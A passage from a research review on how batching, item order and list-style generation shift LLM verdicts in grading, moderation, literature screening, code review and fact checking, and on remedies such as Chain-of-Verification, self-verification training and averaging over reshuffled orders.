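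*Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in document search. The researchers trained five models to score up to 20 passages per prompt for relevance, and each model kept the passages that scored above a cutoff. The models were within 0.010 of each other on a standard measure of ranking quality. But when the researchers shuffled the passages, the overlap between the sets a model kept before and after ranged from 0.66 for the least stable model to 0.84 for the most stable.

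The prompt for these models ended with a ready-made answer containing a placeholder for each score. The program read the probabilities of the possible scores at every placeholder in one pass, so no score could depend on an earlier one. Shuffling could still change decisions by changing the order of the passages. It could also change which passages appeared together, because a search returned more than fit in one prompt.

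### Earlier verdicts or neighbouring texts

When a model writes the list itself, both its earlier verdicts and the texts of neighbouring items can affect a verdict. Xie and Alanwar tested both effects on 200 items per task, placing each item in the middle or at the end of a batch of 25. They let the model write its verdicts in order and stopped it just before the digit for that item. They then changed either the earlier verdicts or the neighbours' texts and measured the model's probabilities for the item's verdict. With no edits, this procedure reproduced the model's original verdict in 97.8% to 99.5% of cases.

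| Edit | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Earlier verdicts taken from another batch | 7–23% |
| Neighbours' texts taken from another batch | 9–26% |
| Both taken from another batch | 9–22% |
| Model's own earlier verdicts shuffled | 5–19% |
| Earlier verdicts replaced with those the model gives the same items alone | 2–12% |
| Earlier verdicts lowered by one level | 8–54% |
| Item judged first, with the prompt unchanged | 6–22% |

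Changing either the verdicts or the texts can change a decision. Neither has a clearly stronger effect, and their effects are not additive. For GLM-4-9B on science answers, replacing the verdicts changed 21% of decisions, replacing the texts changed 26%, and replacing both changed only 14%. In seven of the ten combinations of model and task, replacing both had a smaller effect than replacing either one alone.

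This is probably because editing one channel creates a mismatch. If the texts come from one batch and the verdicts from another, a harmless comment may be paired with a high harm rating, or a wrong answer with full marks. Taking both from the same batch removes the mismatch. In the clearest cases, the model was less certain with the mismatched versions than with either of the consistent ones. The flip rates for single edits may therefore include some confusion that wouldn't occur in normal use, and subtracting one from another doesn't show how much each channel contributes.

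The values of the earlier verdicts clearly matter. Lowering them all by one level changed up to 54% of decisions, though the model might never write a list of such unusually low marks itself. Replacing the earlier verdicts with those the model gives when it grades each item alone had the smallest effect of the edits in the table. Those verdicts fit the texts, so they create less of a mismatch.

The last edit in the table comes closest to testing writing order alone. It kept the prompt, and so the reading order, the same but made the model judge the chosen item first. This changed 6% to 22% of decisions. Part of the effect could come from the unusual format, since the answer starts with an item from the middle or end of the list.

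The text channel can also change verdicts without any list. Xie and Alanwar first noticed the problem in a moderation system for Chinese video comments, where a closed model judged each comment separately but had all 16 comments in the request as context. On two test sets, judging comments in these groups instead of one per request changed 9.2% and 10.7% of decisions. Rerunning the same groups changed 1.7% and 1.5%.

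### The case for batching

Batching can change decisions without making them worse. When the four larger models Xie and Alanwar tested judged comments for harm, their AUROC was 0.011 to 0.057 higher in batches than when they judged each comment alone, partly because they gave many comments the same level when judging them alone. Batching is also much cheaper, and most studies find it lowers accuracy only slightly.

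Pipal and colleagues, whose 80% savings and small loss of accuracy were described earlier, ran the broadest test. They had eight commercial models code 3,962 tweets about content moderation on up to four questions, such as a tweet's topic, in batches of 1 to 1,000. Claude Haiku 4.5 never lost more than 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, but GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano lost 27 to 36 points in batches of 250 or more, and many of their answers were in a format the program couldn't read.

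Several models chose topics more accurately in larger batches. Pipal and colleagues suggest that the other tweets help a model distinguish between topics. The text channel can therefore be useful, but it also makes a tweet's label depend on the other tweets in its batch.

Asking more questions about each tweet also lowered accuracy. With up to ten questions at once, every model except GPT-5-nano lost at most 2.2 points. With 25 questions, seven of the eight models lost 1.6 to 6.1 points. When Pipal and colleagues padded a four-question prompt with background text to the same length, accuracy stayed at the four-question level, so the loss came from the extra questions, not the longer prompt.

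Pipal and colleagues point out that the error from batching is smaller than the disagreement between the human coders, who differed on 6% to 21% of labels. This is a fair comparison for average error. But they used the same shuffled order of tweets throughout, so they couldn't measure how many labels another order would have changed.

*PromptPack* (2026) reports similar results for labelling advertisements in commercial use. With 20 advertisements per prompt, the labels from four commercial models were almost as useful for finding relevant advertisements, and AUROC fell by at most 0.012. For GPT-4.1-nano, the time per 1,000 advertisements fell from 71 to 28 seconds.

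Weaker models can handle fewer items per prompt. *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (2026) tested three Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Their accuracy was steady in batches of fewer than 16 news stories or 8 maths problems but dropped sharply in larger batches, especially for the smallest model.

Newer models can also fail to return a usable list, though this failure is easy to notice. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 gave unusable output for 68% of items in one task with long coding instructions.

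### Screening papers for a systematic review

A systematic review summarises all the research on a question. Reviewers first go through hundreds or thousands of titles and abstracts to decide which papers to read in full. Missing a relevant paper at this stage is worse than reading an irrelevant one.

In *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026) had four reasoning models screen 790 references for a review of stem cell treatment after heart attacks. Of these references, 93 were relevant. The researchers measured sensitivity, the share of relevant references that a model finds. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a sensitivity of 0.98 with all 790 references in one prompt and at least 0.99 in all smaller batches. GPT-5 mini's sensitivity fell from 0.88 in batches of 200 to 0.48 in batches of 400. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from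 0.85 with one reference per prompt to 0.98 with 200.

These results provide little evidence about whether verdicts depend on order. Fagerberg and colleagues ran each batch size ten times, but always with the references in the same sequence. Most of the task was also fairly easy, since they describe 651 of the 790 references as easy to exclude. They also instructed the model to include any reference from the same study as one already included, so some verdicts were supposed to depend on earlier ones.

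*Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026) reports how many individual decisions changed with batching. Two models screened papers for five software engineering reviews, first one at a time and then in batches of 20. Depending on the review, batching changed 5.6% to 26.7% of Llama-3.3-70B's decisions and 1.3% to 14.0% of GPT-5-mini's.

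In one review of 2,048 papers, 71 of them relevant, batching raised Llama's F2 score from 0.37 to 0.46 even though it made 85 decisions worse and corrected only 29. F2 is a version of F1 that gives more weight to finding the relevant papers. In batches, Llama included 101 papers that it had excluded when it screened them alone, and only 29 of those were relevant.

Of the 85 worse decisions, 72 were irrelevant papers that Llama added and 13 were relevant papers that it dropped. Overall, it still found 16 more relevant papers, and most reviewers would accept reading 72 irrelevant ones to get them, so the F2 score isn't misleading here. But the score alone doesn't show the loss of the 13 relevant papers.

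In the four reviews where fewer than 20% of papers were relevant, batching raised the share of papers that Llama included by 3.5 to 10.5 percentage points. In the fifth, where 53% were relevant, it lowered the share by 25.3 points. Hida and colleagues suggest that the model may tend to include a moderate share of each batch, but only one of their reviews had a high share of relevant papers.

They also ran each condition only once, so some of the changes might be ordinary variation between runs. This is unlikely for Llama, because none of its 6,642 decisions changed when they added a sentence to the batch prompt about the expected share of relevant papers. The same sentence changed 0.9% to 9.3% of GPT-5-mini's decisions, so variation between runs or sensitivity to wording could explain a good part of its flips.

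The screening studies and the tweet study are therefore compatible with Xie and Alanwar's results. Accuracy, sensitivity and F2 all depend on totals, where changes in opposite directions cancel out. Someone estimating what percentage of tweets mention a topic may need only the total to be right, though Gemma's drop from 49% to 31% shows that totals can shift too. When grading students, each mark has to be right, because a mark that is too high for one student doesn't make up for a mark that is too low for another.

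### Reasoning models and newer models

*Reasoning Under Constraint* (Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues, 2025) tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, on questions from 13 benchmarks, including maths and science problems, given either one at a time or in batches of up to 15. Average accuracy rose from 75.0% with single questions to 78.2% with batches of 15, and the models wrote 76% less reasoning per question.

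Batching helped partly because models given one question at a time sometimes reasoned for so long that they ran out of room to answer, which counted as a wrong answer. In a batch, the models also reused patterns from earlier questions, which helps in maths but would be unfair in an exam. The average gain depends heavily on a few tests. On one, which involves checking scientific claims against tables, DeepSeek-R1 went from 71% to 97%, which accounts for over a third of its total gain. Srivastava and colleagues didn't report how many individual answers changed from right to wrong.

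In *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Grok-4.1-Fast grade 50 reports by graduate students, both separately and one after another in a single conversation that kept all the earlier reports and grades. They ran the conversation in alphabetical order of file name and in reverse. In both orders, the grades differed significantly from those given separately.

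The students' relative standing changed as well. Zhou and colleagues measured this with an intraclass correlation, where 1 means two sets of grades keep the same differences between students. It was 0.53 between the two orders, and 0.37 between alphabetical order and separate grading. Repeated runs of separate grading agreed more closely with each other, at 0.67 or above, so random variation probably doesn't explain the whole difference. However, those repeated runs covered all 180 reports in the course, not just these 50. Like Armstrong's and Kang's experiments, this one used a conversation instead of a single list.

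Including other items in the prompt also affects GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are newer and more capable than the models in most of these studies. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) asked them to correct the grammar of 4,384 sentences with as few edits as possible. As the batches grew, GPT-5.4's average fell from 1.64 to 1.22 edits per sentence, and the share of sentences it left unchanged, which amounts to judging them correct, rose from 37.3% to 45.1%. Claude Opus 4.6's average also fell, from 1.28 to 1.11, but it left about 36% of sentences unchanged in both the smallest and the largest batches. Because that share is a total, Claude may have left different sentences unchanged at each batch size.

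## Critiques, flagged issues and fact checks written as a list

A model that reviews a program or a scientific paper has to choose which problems to raise, in what order, and when to stop, whereas a model that grades a batch of exam answers gives a verdict on every one. In a review, an order effect can therefore leave a problem out altogether, and readers can't tell from the list that it is missing.

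When a model lists critiques, flagged issues or fact checks, it may start with the point it is surest of. Later points could then be less accurate even if the earlier ones had no influence on them, as with the tags in a multi-label list. Earlier points may also steer the model towards similar problems or away from different ones. After each point, the model either adds another or ends the list, so a problem may be missing because the model never detected it, because an earlier point steered the model away from it, or because the list ended too soon.

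### What a list leaves out

A model can often find more issues than it reports. Sun, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation*, had DeepSeek-V3 review 1,438 code changes that human reviewers had already commented on. One prompt asked for the most important issue, and the other asked for a ranked list of all issues. A second model revised the code in response to each comment, and a comment counted as a match if the revised code was identical to the final human revision. The single issue matched in 17.15% of cases, while the lists, which averaged 3.1 comments, contained at least one match in 21.83%.

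A longer list has more chances to match, so it can match more often even if its comments are no better. When the prompt also included related code, the single issue matched in 18.3% of cases and the first comment in the list in 19.0%. Counting the whole list of about four comments raised the rate to 25.6%, so nearly all of the gain came from the later comments. Sun and colleagues advise developers to ask for every issue but not to trust the model's ranking.

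Even the full list is incomplete. Combining the lists from two runs of the same prompt raised the number of matched cases from 314 to 353, although the settings kept randomness to a minimum. But many omissions persist when the model tries again. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026), a paper on translating mathematics into a form computers can check, seven models each had three attempts to identify the defects in each faulty item. On average, a model missed 64.0% of the defects in all three attempts. The models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, so the problem isn't limited to old models. These defects may be hard to spot, or each list may have started with similar points that led the model to leave them out.

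Models also differ in when they stop listing. *PROBE* (2026), a test in which ten models searched whole software projects for bugs, reports that stronger models and more reasoning effort mostly increased the number of findings, not their quality. One model may therefore find more bugs than another only because it keeps listing for longer.

Handling many problems in one run can be harder even when the model doesn't have to find them. In *SWE-sweep*, Lieret, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models the locations of 684 bugs in 20 software projects. GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 19.2% of them when one run covered all the bugs in a project, and 39.2% when each bug had its own run. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna fixed 10.7% and 31.3%, respectively.

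Steering is only one possible reason for this gap. The bugs in a single run shared a limit of 1,000 steps and 12 hours, and the model may have stopped early. The scoring also puts the single run at a disadvantage. A fix counts only if the project's existing tests still pass, so one harmful change can cancel every other fix in the run.

### Scoring the order of flaws

A good reviewer puts serious problems before trivial ones. *PRISM* (Loc, Viet and colleagues, 2026) measured this ordering in human reviews and in those of five automated systems, using 600 machine-learning papers. An LLM judge extracted the flaws from each review, checked them against the paper and labelled the valid ones as critical or minor.

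A critical flaw has a weight of 2 and a minor flaw a weight of 1. The score divides each weight by log2(p + 1), where p is the flaw's position in the review, so a flaw counts for less further down. It then compares the total with that of the ideal order, in which all critical flaws come first. Loc and colleagues give the example of a review with four valid flaws in the order minor, critical, minor, critical:

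1/log2(2) + 2/log2(3) + 1/log2(4) + 2/log2(5) = 1 + 1.262 + 0.5 + 0.861 = 3.623

The ideal order would give 2 + 1.262 + 0.5 + 0.431 = 4.193, so the score is 3.623 / 4.193 = 0.864. Even the worst order of these flaws, with both minor ones first, would score 0.833, which leaves little room for differences between reviewers. Human reviews and the five systems all averaged between 0.967 and 0.984. The ranking changed with the judge and the prompt, so Loc and colleagues draw no conclusion from it.

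A high score is no evidence that the reviewer judged each flaw independently. Suppose a model lists one critical flaw, overlooks a second because it has already written the first, and then adds two trivial complaints. The review scores a perfect 1 because the only critical flaw it lists comes first. A reviewer who assessed all four flaws independently but listed them in page order could score 0.833.

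The score doesn't penalise omissions either. The system SEA-E had the best average for order, 0.984, but found only 19.7% of the critical flaws that the judge had confirmed across all the reviews of a paper. Another system, Reviewer2, scored 0.972 for order and found 64.4%.

### A test that separates the causes

An experimenter could separate the three causes by giving the model a text with several known flaws and writing the first issue in its answer, much as Armstrong inserted a "Yes" or "No". The inserted issue would be true in one condition and false in another, and in a third the model would start the list itself. The experimenter would then count how often each of the other known flaws appears and how many of the issues the model adds are right.

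Each condition would need two versions, one where the model can stop at any point and one where it must continue until it has written three issues besides the true and false ones used for the test. The table shows invented results for one known flaw, B.

| First issue | B appears, model free to stop | B appears, fixed length |
|---|---|---|
| None inserted | 60% | 70% |
| True | 45% | 70% |
| False | 45% | 50% |

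In this example, the true issue makes B less common only when the model is free to stop, so it shortens the list. The false issue makes B less common even at a fixed length, so it leads the model to list other issues instead. If all the model did was write its surest points first, B would appear equally often in all three rows of each column, although later issues would still be less accurate.

The inserted issues should come from lists the model wrote, because the model may react differently to text it would never write. The true and false issues should be similar in length and tone. B should also be unrelated to the true issue, since one flaw can be a good reason to look for another. For example, a reviewer who notices that a study had only 12 participants has good reason to check its statistics closely.

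Nobody seems to have published this test for a language model that reviews code, and the same may be true for peer review and error annotation. *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) ran a similar experiment with 85 software developers. Each developer reviewed a code change in which another reviewer's comment about a bug was either visible or hidden. The change also contained a second bug of the same type and one of a different type.

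The researchers expected a comment about one bug to help developers find another of the same type and distract them from a different type. But the comment made a difference for only one of the four bugs they examined. Developers who saw a comment about a missing check for empty ("null") values, which reviewers often overlook, were more likely to find another missing check. They were no less likely to find the other type of bug. With 85 people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. It also didn't test false comments, and reading someone else's comment is different from continuing one's own list.

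*Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) describes a peer-review system in which five critics, each looking for a different kind of weakness, work separately so that early claims don't suppress other views. On 100 papers, the system found 36.1% of the known limitations, compared with 32.6% for a single critic that reasoned step by step. Its precision, the share of its points that matched a known limitation, was 40.3%, compared with 22.5% for the single critic. The comparison doesn't show how much keeping the critics apart helped, because the system also gave each critic a speciality, made it defend its claims against an opponent and had a panel review the results.

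### After a false first sentence

In the closest experiment with a language model, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people (*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*). The share of correct facts was 94.5% when they requested about 100 words and 90.5% when they requested about 500.

One experiment tested whether early mistakes caused later ones by having GPT-4o continue each biography from either its original first sentence or a false version of it. For Harrison Ford, the false version changed the date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943.

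| Share of facts correct | Original first sentence | False first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.08% | 82.95% |
| Second sentence | 92.01% | 91.50% |
| Everything after the first sentence | 90.79% | 91.17% |

The false sentence had almost no effect on the accuracy of the rest. In the unaltered biographies, an error in one fact made an error in the next slightly more likely (a correlation of about 0.1), but the effect didn't last. The amount of preceding text didn't affect accuracy either. Accuracy fell more when GPT-4o kept writing about one topic than when it covered several, so Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model uses up its more reliable facts first. This supports the explanation that a model lists the points it is most confident in first.

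The selection of facts may have changed a little. The average number of facts after the first sentence fell from 60.4 to 58.6, and some details disappeared. But Zhao and colleagues focused on accuracy and didn't track how often each fact appeared, as the proposed test would. A wrong date of birth also has little bearing on which films an actor made. A false first criticism could have more influence on later points if they are meant to support it.

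### Claims made to support a wrong answer

An earlier mistake can matter much more when the model has to justify it. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes/no questions, on whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. Both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and then explained their answer.

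When the answer was wrong, the explanation contained a false claim to support it. For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9677 was not prime because it equalled 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. The researchers then asked the same model about the supporting claim in a new conversation, such as whether 9677 was divisible by 13. The table shows how often the models rejected their own claims.

| Questions | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: claims rejected | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: claims rejected |
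|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 410 | 96.6% | 442 | 94.3% |
| Prime numbers | 339 | 36.9% | 374 | 92.5% |
| Senators | 153 | 68.6% | 435 | 74.3% |
| Average of the three | | 67.37% | | 87.03% |

(One of the figures for ChatGPT on senators must be wrong, because the paper also gives the count as 98 of 153, which is 64.1%.)

Zhang and colleagues call this hallucination snowballing. They think the model makes the false claim to stay consistent with its first word, not because it lacks the knowledge. The rejection rates fit this explanation but don't prove it. The right response to every follow-up question about a false claim was to reject it, so a model that tends to say no would also have done well. Checking one factor is also easier than deciding whether a number is prime, so the follow-up question changed the task as well as hiding the earlier answer.

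Asking the models to reason step by step before answering cut the average error rate from 60.13% to 9.40% for ChatGPT and from 83.40% to 3.87% for GPT-4. Mistakes within the reasoning could still lead to more mistakes. When asked separately, GPT-4 rejected the false claims behind 55 of the 58 wrong answers it still gave. Current models usually reason before they answer, so these error rates are a poor guide to how they perform. But a review that opens with its verdict still puts the answer first, so the model has to write criticisms that justify a conclusion it has already stated.

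### Chain-of-Verification

If a model rejects its own false claims when it sees them alone, it might be able to correct a draft this way. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a method with four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer. Asked for politicians born in New York, it might list Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg.
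2. It reads the draft and plans questions to check it, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. It answers these questions from memory, without a search engine. Clinton, it says, was born in Chicago.
4. It revises the draft in light of the answers and drops Clinton from the list.

The variants differ in the third step. In the joint variant, the model writes the questions and answers in a single generation, with the draft in view. The two-step variant puts the questions into a new prompt without the draft, and the model answers them one after another. The factored variant gives each question its own prompt. Besides its own question and some worked examples, each answer can depend on the following:

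| Variant | Draft | Other questions | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | yes | those already written | those already written |
| Two-step | no | all | those already written |
| Factored | no | none | none |
| Factor-plus-revise | no | none | none |

Factor-plus-revise answers the questions as the factored variant does, but adds a check before the final revision. For each question, the model gets a separate prompt containing the draft, the question and its answer, and judges whether they are consistent. In all four variants, the model has both the draft and the answers in context when it writes the final version.

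Dhuliawala and colleagues tested the method with Llama 65B on four tasks. The first had 56 questions about people of a given profession born in a given city, and the second had 55 harder requests for lists, such as Mexican animated horror films. The third had 418 factual questions with more than one answer, and the fourth asked for biographies. Precision is the share of listed names that are correct, and the biography score is the percentage of facts for which an automatic checker found support.

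| Variant | Birthplaces (precision) | Harder lists (precision) | Several answers (F1) | Biographies (score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 55.9 |
| Joint | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 60.8 |
| Two-step | 0.36 | 0.21 | not reported | not reported |
| Factored | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 63.7 |
| Factor-plus-revise | not reported | not reported | not reported | 71.4 |

The comparison between joint and two-step comes closest to isolating the effect of hiding the draft, although two-step also moves the answers to a separate prompt from the planning. From joint to two-step, precision rose by 0.07 on birthplaces and 0.06 on the harder lists. The comparison between two-step and factored isolates the effect of splitting up the questions, because the draft is hidden in both. From two-step to factored, precision fell by 0.04 on birthplaces and rose by 0.01 on the harder lists.

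Hiding the draft therefore seems to have helped, while splitting up the questions made no clear difference. Both conclusions rest on about 55 questions per task and have no margins of error. The precision of 0.21 for the two-step variant on the harder lists is also doubtful, because the paper reports an average of 0.50 correct and 0.52 incorrect names per answer, which would mean a precision of 0.49.

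Results on the other two tasks can't separate these effects because going from joint to factored changes both at once. The largest gain on biographies, from 63.7 to 71.4, came from the added consistency check, in which the model can see the draft again. On birthplaces, most of the gain over the draft came from the joint variant, so checking helped even with the draft in view.

Precision can also rise because the model leaves more out. With the two-step variant, the average number of wrong names in answers about birthplaces fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the average number of correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. The method is designed to check what is already in the draft, so for a list of criticisms, it could remove false ones but might do little about a flaw the model never raised.

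Hiding the draft may not be enough if the question repeats its claim. "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" reveals what the draft said, which "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" would not. On the harder lists, the factored variant had a precision of 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes/no questions. In the joint variant, where the draft was visible anyway, both types scored 0.15. These differences are small, but Dhuliawala and colleagues also observed that ChatGPT tended to agree with claims in yes/no questions whether they were true or false.

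The paper also reports that about 17% of the names in the birthplace task's drafts were correct, while the model answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly. These figures don't measure the effect of hiding the draft, because naming people born in a city is a different task from giving a named person's birthplace.

### Training a model to check itself

Chain-of-Verification needs extra prompts for every answer. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, train the model to do the checking within its own answer, using a method called VeriFY. They build a training example for each factual question in five stages:

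1. The model answers the question.
2. A more capable model writes a related question that probes this answer.
3. The first model answers the related question without seeing its own first answer.
4. It answers the original question again, this time with the related question and its answer in view.
5. A judge model decides whether the two answers to the original question are consistent. If they are, the example ends with the answer, and if not, with a refusal to answer.

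Some of these examples contain wrong answers, and ordinary training would make the model more likely to repeat them. Altinisik and colleagues therefore use loss masking, which excludes chosen parts of an example from what the model learns to write but leaves them in its input. Minimal masking excludes only the stages with wrong answers. Span masking excludes everything up to and including the last wrong answer. For example, if the answers in stages 1 and 4 are wrong, minimal masking excludes those two stages, while span masking excludes stages 1 to 4, so the model learns to write only the consistency judgment.

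The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model, on trivia questions. Self-consistency is a simpler method in which the model declines to answer if its answers differ across attempts.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.0% | 22.0% | 0.9% |
| Self-consistency | 74.0% | 11.3% | 14.6% |
| VeriFY, no masking | 70.5% | 6.6% | 22.9% |
| VeriFY, minimal masking | 74.3% | 9.7% | 16.0% |
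| VeriFY, span masking | 74.7% | 10.0% | 15.3% |

Training without masking gave the fewest wrong answers, which is surprising if the wrong answers in the examples do harm. It also gave the fewest correct answers, because the model declined more often. For this model, masking mainly made it answer more often. The Llama-3.2-3B results fit the intended explanation better. Compared with no masking, minimal masking gave more correct answers (62.3% against 60.5%) and fewer wrong ones (12.4% against 14.9%).

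These results compare ways of masking and don't test whether the check works better when the first answer is hidden. The researchers hid that answer only while preparing the training examples. The trained model writes the whole sequence in one generation, so its first answer is in its context when it answers the related question, as in the joint variant of Chain-of-Verification. Its checks can therefore depend on the answer they are supposed to test, even though it learned from independent checks.

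## Reshuffling the order and averaging the results

When the order of a list changes the judgments, one remedy is to ask for the list in several orders and combine the answers. This is permutation averaging, and it has four steps:

1. Choose the orders, such as five random shuffles of the same 25 exam answers.
2. Have the model write a complete list of judgments for each order.
3. Match every judgment to its item, because the third mark in one list may belong to a different student than the third mark in another.
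4. For each item, average the scores or take a majority vote.

Matching answers across reshuffled runs requires a label for each item. Lin, Diesendruck and colleagues (2024) proposed majority votes over reshuffled batches in *BatchPrompt*, and numbered the items in every prompt. Without numbers, the model could return 15 answers for 16 items. Tags are also easy to match, since a tag missing from a list counts as a "no". Critiques are harder, because the model may word the same complaint differently each time. Lin and colleagues think their method may not suit tasks such as summarisation, where answers vary widely from run to run.

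Voting on related tags one at a time can produce a set that the model never generated. If one list contains tags A and B, another A and C, and another B and C, each tag gets two votes out of three, so a majority vote selects all three.

### Votes over reshuffled batches

One question Lin and colleagues used was whether the Song of Songs is in the Old Testament. With 16 questions per prompt, the model answered yes when this question was in slot 1, 6 or 12, but no when it was in slot 4 or 8. The vote was three to two for yes, the right answer.

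Voting helps if the model gets an item right in most orders. Suppose a model answers a yes/no question correctly in 60% of orders, and that the orders are independent. A majority vote over nine orders is then correct 73% of the time. But if the model is correct in only 40% of orders, the vote is correct 27% of the time, so voting makes the wrong answer more consistent.

The table shows Lin and colleagues' accuracy on 320 yes/no questions about short passages.

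| Model and batch size | 1 order | 3 orders | 5 orders | 9 orders | One question per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, 16 questions | 77.5% | 80.0% | 79.7% | 81.3% | 86.8% |
| GPT-3.5, 32 questions | 70.0% | 75.9% | 77.2% | 77.8% | 86.8% |
| GPT-4, 32 questions | 87.8% | 89.7% | 90.6% | 90.9% | 90.6% |
| GPT-4, 64 questions | 72.8% | 76.8% | 82.8% | 86.3% | 90.6% |

Voting recovered most of the accuracy that GPT-4 lost in large batches, but GPT-3.5 stayed well below its accuracy on single questions (both models are now old). GPT-4's 90.9% is only one question out of 320 above 90.6%, so it is not a real improvement.

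Each extra order uses as many input tokens as the first. Lin and colleagues found that nine or more rounds could use more input tokens than asking each question separately. To save tokens, they had the model label each answer "confident" or "not confident", and dropped a question once it had received the same confident answer twice in a row. With 32 questions per prompt and up to five rounds, GPT-4 reached 90.9% accuracy using 28% of the input tokens needed to ask each question separately.

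This shortcut relies on the model's confidence, but the model had been sure about many of the items whose verdicts flipped in Xie and Alanwar's experiments. Two confident answers in a row may just mean that the first two orders happened to bias the verdict in the same direction.

A ranked list has no scores to average, so *Found in the Middle* (2023) shuffles the input, collects the rankings and picks the central one, which differs from the others on the fewest pairs in total. For the rankings ABC, BAC and ACB, the central ranking is ABC, because each of the other two differs from it on only one pair.

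### A balanced set of orders

Rotating the list is a simple way to choose four of the 24 possible orders of four criteria:

| Order | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | coherence | consistency | fluency | relevance |
| 2 | consistency | fluency | relevance | coherence |
| 3 | fluency | relevance | coherence | consistency |
| 4 | relevance | coherence | consistency | fluency |

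Each criterion appears once in every position, so a tendency to give lower scores at the end of the list affects all four equally. But coherence comes before consistency in three of the four orders, and so does consistency before fluency, fluency before relevance, and relevance before coherence. If the scores for coherence and consistency influence each other, coherence will influence consistency three times as often as the reverse.

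Xu and colleagues avoid this imbalance by adding the same four orders in reverse, which doubles the cost. As noted earlier, some criteria still never come directly after certain others. Writing A, B, C and D for the criteria, the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB solve both problems with only four calls. Each criterion appears once in every position, comes before each other criterion in two orders, and comes directly after each other criterion exactly once. (Statisticians call this a Williams design.)

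*Rotation Is Not Enough* (2026) also proposes sets of orders that reduce the variation due to order without requiring more computation than rotation. It warns that a check for order effects can't detect effects that arise only in orders it doesn't test. For example, a check that uses only the four rotations can't show what happens when fluency comes directly before consistency, because none of the rotations contains that sequence.

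### Consistent scores can still be wrong

Averaging over orders doesn't necessarily bring a score closer to the one the text deserves. The anchored judge from the section on scoring criteria lets its first score pull the second towards it. For a summary that deserved 4 for coherence and 2 for consistency, it gave 4 and 3 when it scored coherence first, and 3 and 2 when it scored consistency first. The averages are 3.5 and 2.5, each half a point off.

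These scores are identical to those of the impression judge, which had no order effect but gave scores that were too similar because of an overall impression. Averaging has removed the order effect but left this halo effect. It also leaves any error that occurs in every order, such as a judge's general leniency.

Xu and colleagues tested whether averaging over criterion orders brings scores closer to human ratings. Each judge scored every story 12 times and every summary 8 times, using balanced orders, random orders or one fixed order. All three methods used the same number of calls, so extra calls couldn't explain any advantage of balanced orders. The table shows the correlation with human ratings, averaged over the criteria.

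| Judge | Stories: balanced | Stories: random | Stories: fixed | Summaries: balanced | Summaries: random | Summaries: fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.290 | 0.283 | 0.201 | 0.433 | 0.434 | 0.399 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.323 | 0.335 | 0.300 | 0.421 | 0.418 | 0.400 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.263 | 0.259 | 0.244 | 0.444 | 0.428 | 0.423 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.337 | 0.337 | 0.330 | 0.451 | 0.445 | 0.445 |
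| Gemma-3-12B | 0.381 | 0.393 | 0.338 | 0.486 | 0.481 | 0.455 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.354 | 0.343 | 0.347 | 0.507 | 0.504 | 0.483 |

Balanced orders did better than the fixed order in all 12 comparisons, but the difference was statistically significant in only six. Random orders did about as well as balanced ones, differing by at most 0.02. A few random shuffles therefore seem to be enough to improve agreement with people.

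Giving each method the same number of calls doesn't fully control for the effect of averaging. By default, the judges always took the most probable token, so repeating the same prompt gave nearly the same scores. Averaging therefore did little for the fixed order, while the random and balanced orders produced scores that differed. Random orders did as well as balanced ones, so most of the gain probably comes from averaging varied scores rather than from putting each criterion in every position equally often.

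The judges with the largest order effects didn't gain the most from averaging. Criterion order moved Qwen3.5-9B's average scores more than any other judge's, but its correlations rose by only about 0.02. GPT-OSS-20B had some of the smallest shifts and the largest gain, 0.09 on the stories. This may be because a correlation doesn't change when every text's score shifts by the same amount. If putting engagement first adds half a point to every story's score, averaging over orders changes the scores but not the correlation.

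Xu and colleagues tested other remedies only for the order of the score options, in a setup where the judge gives a single score. Averaging over three orders gave 70% of the improvement from ten orders, and averaging over five gave 87%. Repeating one order ten times gave only 8%.

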